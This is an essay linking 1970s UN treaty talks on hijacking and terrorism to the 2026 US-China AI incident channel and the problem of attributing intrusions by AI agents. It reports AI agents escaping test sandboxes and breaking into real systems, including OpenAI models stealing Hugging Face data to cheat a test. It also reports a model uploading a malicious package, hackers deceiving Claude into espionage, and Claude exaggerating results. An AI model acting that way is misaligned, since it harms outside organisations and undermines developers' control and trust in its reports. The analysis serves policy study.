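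Joseph Warioba of Tanzania attacked this distinction on 16 November, in a speech summarised in the United Nations' *Sixth Committee, 1362nd Meeting* (1972). He said the agenda item was too wide because it seemed to include liberation movements, and too narrow because it left out violence by states. In Tanzania's capital, Dar es Salaam, a parcel bomb had killed the president of Frelimo, the movement fighting Portuguese rule in Mozambique. Warioba complained that the countries now condemning terrorism had said nothing about the killing, and he suspected that for some people terrorism was "only that which was directed against them".

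Warioba also cited the aviation treaties in arguing against the American approach. Governments had followed the Tokyo Convention with the Hague and Montreal conventions because attackers kept finding new methods, and he expected the same to happen with terrorism if nobody dealt with its causes. He thought the real purpose of the American approach was to force some states to accept the wishes of others, and cited the proposal for sanctions in ICAO as evidence. His position was consistent with Tanzania's vote against the central article of the Hague Convention in 1970.

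Canada and the Netherlands argued for a treaty at the same meeting. The Canadian delegate said that existing agreements on piracy, hijacking and similar crimes applied to the act "regardless of its motive". He was right about hijacking but not about piracy, which the law of the sea defines as an act for private ends. The Dutch delegate answered the complaint about states by saying that other rules and UN committees already dealt with state violence. He also argued that if the laws of war protected civilians on a battlefield, people far from any battlefield deserved at least as much protection.

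That was a reasonable legal answer, but it did not address African governments' practical worry. They feared that South Africa or Rhodesia, both ruled by white minorities, would use a vague definition to label any opponent a terrorist. David Newsom, the State Department's senior official for Africa, went to New York on 8 November to reassure them. He offered one working group on the causes of terrorism and another on measures against it. He also told them that liberation movements had a right to exist but not to use violence, which amounted to a refusal for governments that supported armed movements in southern Africa.

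The United States had trouble with its friends as well. Israel's ambassador, Yosef Tekoah, wanted the UN to treat terrorist attacks as acts of war, which undermined the American claim that they were ordinary crimes. France did not want to damage its relations with Arab governments. When the treaty failed, George H. W. Bush, then the American ambassador to the UN, blamed both countries. They probably made his work harder, but they did not decide the vote, since the resolution would have passed even if all seventeen abstaining states had voted against it.

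Resolution 3034 supported national liberation movements and set up a committee of 35 states to study terrorism further. The committee met in the summer of 1973 and made no real progress. According to Franck and Lockwood, its non-aligned members proposed defining state terrorism as well, and a Syrian submission applied the term to Israel's treatment of the Palestinians and to American actions in Vietnam. Perera recalls in *Declaration on Measures to Eliminate International Terrorism* that the question of how to define terrorism dominated the UN's work on the subject throughout the 1970s. The question was still unresolved in November 1997, when, according to a United Nations record, Pakistan asked the Sixth Committee to add a paragraph to a draft text upholding the legitimacy of liberation struggles.

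### Naming an act and defining a motive

To apply the Hague Convention, a court must determine whether someone on board took control of an aircraft by force or threat, but it need not decide whether Palestinians deserve a state or whether Czechs had good reason to flee. Similarly, the Montreal Convention's preamble, as printed in the United Nations' *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (1975), justifies the treaty by the need to protect people and property, keep air services running and maintain public confidence in flying. Almost any government with an airport could share those interests.

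The terrorism draft required governments to agree about attacks they saw very differently. Pierre, in *Focus on Terrorism*, observed that an attack could seem an outrage to one person and "an unfortunate but necessary step" to another. The American lawyers hoped to avoid this problem by calling every such attack a crime. But their definition included the attacker's political aim, so it applied most obviously to groups whose aims many UN members supported.

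Naming a single act also made it easier for governments to see what they were giving up. An Arab government could agree that hijackers should be prosecuted and still support the Palestinians, who had other ways of fighting Israel. Arafat's objections to hijacking suggest that this concession was fairly small. A general ban on cross-border political violence would have covered most of what some movements did.

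The forum does not fully explain the difference, although agreement was probably easier to reach in a technical body such as ICAO. In early 1971 the Organization of American States, which had no Arab, African or Soviet members, also failed to agree on terrorism in general. Argentina and Brazil wanted a broad treaty that they could use against left-wing guerrillas, while the United States wanted one limited to attacks on diplomats. Six delegations, including Argentina's and Brazil's, walked out. The other thirteen adopted the narrow text with just enough votes.

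The General Assembly adopted a treaty on attacks against diplomats on 14 December 1973, only a year after rejecting the American approach to terrorism. Both superpowers had a direct interest in it. Palestinian gunmen had killed the American ambassador and his deputy in Khartoum that March, and the militant Jewish Defense League had been attacking Soviet offices in New York. Arab and African states wanted to exempt people fighting for self-determination, but the United States and its allies refused. After three weeks of negotiation, the two sides put the language on self-determination in a separate resolution that accompanied the treaty. Each could then claim to have kept its principle. A state that found someone suspected of attacking a diplomat still had to extradite him or submit the case to its prosecutors.

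## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and what the United States and China agreed

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their AI models had entered other organisations' computer systems during testing or training. In late September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They published no rule on which incidents to report, and it is unclear whether the talks planned for November took place.

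### The incidents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on a computer step by step, with little or no supervision. Developers test how well their agents can hack, partly to learn what a criminal could do with them. The agents are supposed to attack only simulated targets, but in several tests in 2026 they reached real ones.

During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts developers' AI models and data. An open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain it, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao Qian, deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers the episode evidence that countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly.

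The evidence is weaker than it sounds because anyone can download and run an open-source model, so the defenders did not need help from Z.ai or permission from the Chinese government. Still, a Chinese model proved useful in an American company's emergency while, as Xiao notes, officials in Washington were considering extra security reviews of such models.

In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and that it had no evidence the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

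Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. British government testers reported another case.

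Anthropic blamed both the misconfiguration and the models' behaviour. It judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models had acted against their developer's intentions. They had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no sign in the four cases that the models had tried to hide their actions.

Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's incident in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

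Anthropic's four cases barely count as the work of rogue agents, meaning agents that do harm nobody directed. Its testers had asked the models to hack, and the models hacked the wrong targets while still trying to do the task. An agent that broke out of a test to pursue its own aim would be more alarming.

The known harm was also much smaller than the 96 deaths from attacks on aviation in 1969 and early 1970. The AI companies mostly described unauthorised access, although a malicious package in a public repository could have spread to anyone who installed it. The break-ins so far have affected governments more like the hijackings of 1961, which worried and embarrassed officials, than like those of 1970.

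### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, where he and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Xiao notes that the two governments had last held one in May 2024. Chinese and American specialists' assessments differed somewhat. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the prospects for cooperation on AI "promising", while *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of experts hosted at Stanford, called the promise of the summit's new channels "uncertain".

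Both governments paid more attention to AI safety that summer. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. In July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries should set up early warning and emergency response systems and keep AI under human control. Neither government had come to trust the other more. Each saw the other as the problem, according to the headline of the PBS News article *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

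US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a channel for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The discussion left out American export controls on AI chips, a far more contentious subject. China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

The two delegations were meeting for economic and trade talks, which helps explain why a treasury secretary was negotiating about AI safety. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. China's commerce ministry counted them as the two sides' first dialogue on AI, presumably since the May summit. That would explain why both governments soon called the November meeting the "next" one.

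Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could still agree on a channel because it did not restrict what either country's companies built.

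### Two versions of one agreement

Each government published its own statement of what they had agreed. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026) quoted its main phrases in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua published the official Chinese list of results on 26 September in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

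| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | "will occur in November 2026" |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

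The two texts are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to use the term. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), also from ChinaTechNews.com, and continued to say "artificial intelligence".

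This is probably a difference in branding, because American officials at the summit briefing used the new term wherever they would previously have said AI. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people. A government that did not want to report an incident could argue that the model involved was not that capable.

AI was not the main result of the summit for either government. It comes seventh of eight in the Chinese list of results, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. The two countries planned a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs but quoted Wang Zichen, a Beijing analyst who thought working-level contacts could make relations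 more stable.

### The November meeting

At a press conference on 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the US-China AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

Unofficial Chinese commentary was more specific. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss") came from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told it that time had been very short in September and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November. The account expected them to work on three things:

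- a common way of classifying AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control;
- rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report;
- a wider discussion in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

It argued for starting with definitions because the two governments cannot coordinate their responses to a major risk unless they agree on what counts as one. It also argued that without reports, nobody can build up a record of cases and learn from them. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, said in the account that the federal government might move slowly and that his state could go first.

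Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech at a National Committee on U.S.-China Relations gala in New York. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Trump had directed the dialogue. Bessent said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

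Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

Trump told NBC that he and China's leader had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The agreement therefore commits neither leader to much. On the same day, Trump also spoke against strong regulation of AI.

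As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a date for the dialogue. A week later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next session as due that month. It is unclear whether officials held it before the end of November or settled any of the questions about reporting. Trump and Xi were expected to have another chance to discuss those questions at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

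### What the channel obliges either side to do

In the September statements, the United States and China agreed to establish a channel but did not promise to use it. Bessent later said that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly through it of a serious incident involving its own models. Neither government has published a text that requires such notice.

The accord between the United States and Cuba was much more precise about which acts it covered and what each government had to do about them. The incident channel is more like the Swiss embassy in Havana, which carried messages between the two governments for twelve years before the accord. Those messages helped get aircraft and passengers home within days, but they did not produce an agreement on hijackers while the two governments wanted different things.

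Washington and Beijing could also already warn each other about an AI incident through their embassies. A special channel would mainly make this faster, by taking a message straight to someone who understood it and could act on it. That depends on who staffs the channel, and EconoTimes observed in mid-November that the public statements do not say who would.

The threshold for a warning is also undefined. Berkowitz noted on the day of the announcement that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. In the break-in at the Australian health service, for example, an American company's model entered a government system but apparently reached no patient records, and the incident harmed neither the United States nor China. Bessent's description might cover such a case, but a rule that required warnings only about danger to the other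 country would not. Australia, which had the most obvious need to know, is not part of the channel.

Some vagueness may be tolerable. When Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, they left each government to judge which emergencies justified using it. But the leaders of two nuclear powers would normally know they were in a crisis. With a rogue AI agent, the first people to know may be a few employees of the company that built it, or of the company it broke into. A government cannot pass on a warning until someone at one of those companies tells it. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis.

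The two governments have also not said what should happen after an alert. The government that receives one might want to ask questions, examine technical evidence or have the agent shut down, but the other has not promised to help with any of this. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. He thought this could lead one of them to mistake a technical failure for an attack.

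### The case for a common interest

Xiao begins by noting that AI risks cross national borders. An agent that escapes from a test can reach any computer connected to the internet, including those in the rival country. Governments may then have little time or information to tell whether the incident is an accident or an attack, so an accident could lead to retaliation that neither government wanted.

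The United States and China might both want fewer rogue agents, and they might both want to avoid a conflict over one. They can share the second interest without agreeing on how to develop AI, how fast, or under what rules, as long as each prefers an accurate warning to a dangerous guess. The channel serves this second interest, which is probably why Trump could accept it while opposing strong regulation.

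Xiao also sees some agreement on the first interest. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called in July for urgent action on the risks of more advanced AI, and the heads of two Chinese developers, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, have spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Companies risk little by making such statements. The four companies that disclosed break-ins by their own models gave stronger evidence that they took the problem seriously, and all four are American. Chinese developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

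Governments had a common interest in stopping hijacking only when both expected to lose from it. When a hijacked American airliner landed in Cuba, the loss fell on the United States. An AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory, however, may well do its first damage to an American company, as happened at Hugging Face. The United States and China therefore each have a reason to control their own country's agents, whatever the other does, much as Cuba had its own reasons to punish hijackers in late 1972.

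But precautions can slow development, which brings back the conflict of interest. A country that takes fewer precautions may gain a lead over its rival, while part of the risk falls abroad. Trump has been reluctant to accept guardrails because he wants to protect American leadership, which suggests that he values this lead highly. Each country would then prefer the other to be careful. They could still share warnings after an accident, but would find it harder to agree on measures to prevent one.

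Xiao does not claim that a shared interest will be enough. She criticises Washington for seeking talks about shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not saying publicly what it wants from the dialogue. She recommends that neither side impose new technology restrictions just before a meeting. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

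Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, is similarly cautious. According to EconoTimes, he thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and that distrust could hinder even that. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a Brookings discussion in October on how to make the talks useful. Most of this debate has been about small steps. Xiao, for example, would start with little more than named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

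### Human misuse and AI acting on its own

Countries can agree that criminals should not misuse AI without agreeing about rogue agents. Xiao separates the two issues using categories from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI risks. Misuse by non-state actors includes a terrorist group using AI to design a biological weapon. Malfunction includes an agent that breaks into a company's systems without anyone telling it to. A third category, systemic risks, covers broader effects such as those on jobs and children.

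Xiao thinks misuse by non-state actors offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The governments' statements support this. The June documents from Washington covered malicious use and threats to infrastructure, as well as model testing. The chair's statement at the Shanghai conference in July called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks. Fraud and attacks on computer systems are already crimes in both countries, and when a person uses AI to commit them, that person can be arrested.

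The history of the 1972 terrorism treaty suggests that governments may find it hard to agree on which cases are misuse by non-state actors. They can all condemn terrorists and still disagree about who counts as one. If the United States accused a group of hackers of working for the Chinese state and China denied it, the two would disagree about whether the case belonged in this category. The category also leaves out what governments themselves do with AI, although Xiao suggests voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities, which could apply to states.

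Rogue agents avoid one of these problems, because they have no cause that a government might want to defend. But a government that reports one has to admit that a leading national company has lost control of its product, and may reveal how capable the product is. Governments had no comparable reason to hide a hijacking, and could hardly have hidden a missing airliner full of passengers.

The two governments' agreement on AI acting on its own has so far been mainly a matter of similar wording. Xi wants AI to remain "under human control", and Bessent wants "human judgment firmly in command". Either phrase could mean preventing agents from escaping, requiring a person to approve important decisions, or keeping AI out of certain military roles. Governments accepted the words "severe penalties" in the Hague Convention partly because each could decide what was severe. They could also interpret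 "human control" as they choose, but unlike "severe penalties", it isn't tied to a clearly defined act.

The official September texts refer only to "incidents", while Yuyuan Tantian's account of the November agenda mentioned models that escape or get out of control and included the question of which of these events a government would have to report. One advantage of the September wording is that it would let a government send a warning before it knew whether a person had directed the agent.

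## Why a rogue AI agent might be taken for a rival's weapon

A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its computers has to work out whether anybody sent it. Security specialists call this attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act and whether a government was behind it. The argument that a government could easily get the answer wrong, and mistake a rogue agent for a weapon, depends on four claims:

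- States already use AI agents to break into computer systems.
- An accident and an attack can look the same to the victim.
- A government can pass off an attack as an accident.
- AI agents are the products of an industry that both rivals prize, whereas hijackers were nobody's product.

There is good evidence for the claim about state use. Nobody has yet documented a government using a false accident as an excuse.

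### State hackers with AI agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

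Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them, trying stolen passwords and sorting the data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours preparing and carrying out a break-in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving permission.

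These agents were less independent than the percentages make them seem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* points out that the hackers monitored the agents, checked their work and redirected them. They had to, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported stealing passwords that didn't work. But if a rival's hackers are known to use agents, a victim that finds one has a reason to suspect those hackers, whether or not it thinks agents work alone.

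It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the Chinese state was involved. Anthropic had "high confidence" that it was, but The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that the company did not name the targets or say how it had identified the hackers. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to "accusations made without evidence". MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

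The United States also plans to use agents. President Trump's cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt agentic AI for network "defense and disruption", which Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* interprets as including offensive operations. Chinese officials who found an AI agent in a Chinese network could cite the strategy as a reason to think that Washington had sent it, although the strategy does not prove that American agents have broken into anything.

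### What the victim of an accident sees

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows what a company could tell about an accidental break-in before anyone explained it. Hugging Face published it on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and knew that an autonomous agent had stolen credentials and moved through several groups of internal computers over a weekend. But it did not know which model powered the agent, or whether someone had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a model that anyone can download. It called the intruder an attacker and reported the incident to law enforcement.

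OpenAI (2026) then explained that its models had been trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might have the solutions, and took them from its production database. Hugging Face could hardly have worked out this motive from the break-in alone.

Like the agent at Hugging Face, the agents in the 2025 espionage campaign stole credentials, moved from one system to another and extracted data much faster than people could. They mostly used ordinary security-testing tools, and the Hugging Face agent also seemed to run on software made for security research.

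Even someone who read the instructions given to a model might not be able to tell whether a break-in was an accident. The hackers in 2025 got Claude to cooperate by saying they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Before its models' accidental break-ins in 2026, Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. A transcript in which a model treats its task as a test could therefore come from a deliberate attack or an accident.

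Identifying the model does not show who was responsible either. In Anthropic's account, the Chinese group used an American model. An agent based on a downloadable Chinese model could belong to a criminal in a third country.

It took less than a week to find out who was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so attribution may be easier than pessimists fear, but conditions were unusually favourable. OpenAI and Hugging Face were both American companies, and OpenAI had noticed the strange activity itself and was willing to admit what had happened. Even then, the first account was incomplete. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also got into four accounts on other services. In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that outside researchers had traced the agents' activity back to May, when they had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts.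 A Chinese ministry investigating an American agent might get less help from the developer and would have more reason to doubt its explanation.

### Using an accident as an excuse

A government whose spies were caught could falsely blame an AI test that went wrong, name a developer and apologise. The accidents of 2026 have made this excuse more believable, because American companies have now given the same explanation truthfully.

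The excuse that an attack was an accident would be difficult to keep up. The developer would have to admit publicly that it had lost control of its product, employees who knew otherwise would have to keep quiet, and the company might face official inquiries. After the Hugging Face break-in, state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI and some members of Congress demanded hearings, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Simply denying involvement would be much easier, so an intelligence service would probably use the accident story only if the victim could already prove where the agent came from.

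False excuses are therefore unlikely to become routine, but a government might still suspect one when the stakes are high, for instance after finding an agent in a military network.

Some cases could be partly accident and partly attack. Just Security warns that states may lose control of agents they have deployed, or that an operation may spread beyond its intended targets. Suppose a state sends an agent to spy on a ministry, and the agent then damages a power company's computers. The state could truthfully deny ordering the damage, but it would still have ordered the intrusion.

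### Products of a prized industry

Governments could easily disown most hijackers, since many were fugitives or people with a grievance. They have much more reason to protect an AI company. Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). A government that thinks this way may play down an accident caused by a leading national company. Its rival may exaggerate the same accident to damage that company or justify restrictions on it. Each therefore has grounds to distrust the other's account of an incident.

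Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that the US and Chinese AI industries are too closely connected for such a simple rivalry. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from launching one, so Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's model, which it could run on its own computers. A ban on Chinese models would have made it harder for an American company to defend itself.

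This is a good argument against judging a model only by its nationality, but governments can depend on each other's products and still have reason to fear them. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, hidden weaknesses that someone could exploit later.

They can also restrain companies they prize. The Center for American Progress, a progressive American research organisation, notes that Washington applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, which took them off the market for weeks. It also thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably worries more about an uncontrollable model from an American company in a hurry than about one from a Chinese company. If that is right, Beijing might readily believe that an American agent had escaped by accident. It would then consider the United States careless rather than hostile, which might still damage relations but would be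 less likely to provoke retaliation.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation using Bayes' rule can show how a government might weigh the evidence. It starts with the odds that the rival ordered the intrusion. For each piece of evidence, it multiplies those odds by the chance of seeing that evidence if the rival ordered the intrusion, divided by the chance of seeing it if the intrusion was an accident. The numbers in this calculation are invented, because too few incidents are known to estimate real ones.

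Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that a rival ordered an AI agent's intrusion and that it was an accident. It then learns that the agent entered a system with no intelligence value. Spies would seldom choose such a target, so the chance of this is 10 per cent if the rival ordered the intrusion and 60 per cent if it was an accident. The odds that the rival ordered it are now 1 to 6, which is a probability of about 14 per cent.

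Suppose the government of the developer's country then sends a prompt warning, and the chance of such a warning is 0.2 after an ordered intrusion and 0.8 after an accident. The warning divides the odds that the intrusion was ordered by four, to 1 to 24, and the probability falls to about 4 per cent.

The result is very different if the agent entered a defence ministry. Suppose an ordered intrusion has a 0.6 chance of reaching this target and an accidental one has a 0.1 chance. The victim's odds that the rival ordered the intrusion are then 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 per cent. The same warning reduces the odds to 1.5 to 1, which is still a probability of 60 per cent.

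The table adds some variations. Except in the last row, the government starts at 50 per cent.

| What the victim knows or assumes | System of no intelligence value | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The target only | 14% | 86% |
| The target, and a prompt warning came | 4% | 60% |
| The target, and no warning came | 40% | 96% |
| A warning came, but half of attackers also send one | 9% | 79% |
| A warning came, but attackers send one as often as honest governments | 14% | 86% |
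| A warning came, but the victim started at 80% | 14% | 86% |

A warning is useful evidence only because attackers are less likely than honest governments to send one. If victims are lenient toward those who warn them, attackers have a reason to send warnings too, and doing so takes almost no effort. Once attackers send warnings as often as honest governments do, a warning should not change the victim's estimate of who was responsible.

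A warning deserves more weight if it arrives before the victim has found the agent, because a spy who sends one that early will probably lose access to the system. A spy gives up much less by warning a victim that already knows about the agent.

Honest governments may also fail to send a prompt warning because they do not know about the accident. OpenAI had deliberately left off some of its usual safeguards during the July test, and it concluded in its technical report that the safeguards it uses for released products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If prompt warnings followed 30 per cent of accidents instead of 80 per cent, a warning would lower the figure for the defence ministry only from 86 to 80 per cent.

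The calculation leaves out criminals, as well as agents that a state sent but lost control of. It also assumes that the victim can easily judge a target's value to a spy, which is doubtful even for Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence service might want the company's credentials and unpublished data, though most people would not think of it as a military target.

### The distrust of 2026

The last row of the table shows that distrust can cancel out the effect of a warning. A government that starts at 80 per cent is as suspicious after the warning as a neutral government was before it. In 2026, the United States and China gave each other several reasons to start well above even odds.

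The longest dispute was about distillation, which means training one model on many of another model's answers. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused actors based mostly in China of using it to copy American models, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic told American lawmakers that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million interactions with Claude, according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*.

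In September, the NSA, an American intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory on distillation with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reported that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai and described their activities as "likely with Chinese government awareness". That phrase extended the complaint from the companies to the Chinese state. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, pointed out that American companies also use distillation, and threatened countermeasures.

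China made its own accusation in July. Reuters reported that a security database run by the industry ministry carried a warning that a "backdoor" in Claude Code could send users' location and identifying information to remote servers without their consent. Anthropic replied that the feature was an experiment to prevent abuse, according to *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute* (McCann, 2026). The two sides disagreed mainly about what the code was for. Investigators of a rogue agent could likewise agree on what it did but not on why.

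On 8 September, Bessent rejected the idea of pausing AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress suggests, optimistically, that a Chinese offer to cooperate could change this view. A government that sees AI as a race it must win may find it easier to believe that a rogue agent from its rival is an attack than an accident. Yet if neither country will slow down for safety, both should expect more accidents, and each should be more willing to believe that the other has had one.

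At about the same time, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published two demands for AI talks. It wanted Washington to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and to prove that any rules would be effective against American companies. It asked whether Washington should first investigate companies such as Anthropic and subject them to outside audits.

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this second demand, citing the state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that requires audits. That is generous, since the audits do not begin until 2028 and the Trump administration's rules for releasing advanced models remain secret. Separating security from competition is a sensible aim, but the distillation dispute shows how difficult it would be. American agencies issued a cybersecurity advisory about distillation, which Beijing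 saw as an attempt to suppress Chinese companies. An agent that escaped from one country's laboratory and copied the other's best model would raise both security and competition concerns.

### Evidence that might convince a rival

In 1961, when the United States and Cuba suspected each other of staging hijackings, officials could at least question a hijacker who had landed in their country. Cuba's record of returning aircraft later helped ease American suspicions. The United States and China do not yet have a comparable record of dealing honestly with AI incidents.

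An AI agent leaves detailed records, but its developer holds many of them and could alter them. If the developer handed over its records before seeing the victim's log, and the two matched event by event, the developer's records would be hard to dismiss as forged. They would show what the agent had done and what instructions it had received, but they might not show whether an intelligence official had secretly asked the developer to set up the test so that the agent would escape.

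Outside experts can help too. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the break-in, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Their reviews were useful evidence for an American audience, but a Chinese ministry would notice that OpenAI had chosen the reviewers and that all three were American. Reviewers from both countries would be more convincing, although the developer might have to show them how a secret model worked.

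A government or company can also make a sacrifice that would be hard for an attacker. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and accepted slower research in exchange for tighter controls. A state that had deliberately used such a model as a weapon would be reluctant to give it up. But outsiders cannot easily confirm that no working copy remains. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a similar problem in arms control. Inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but they would find it much harder to count algorithms or discover everything an algorithm can do.

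The two governments could practise sharing information about incidents that did little harm to either. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face break-in and let them ask questions. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar case for regular contact. Officials who had received several accurate warnings about minor accidents would have some reason to believe a warning about a serious one. But that trust would probably take time to build. Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, recalls that the two governments needed more than a year to agree on a simple statement about keeping nuclear weapons under human control, partly because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk.

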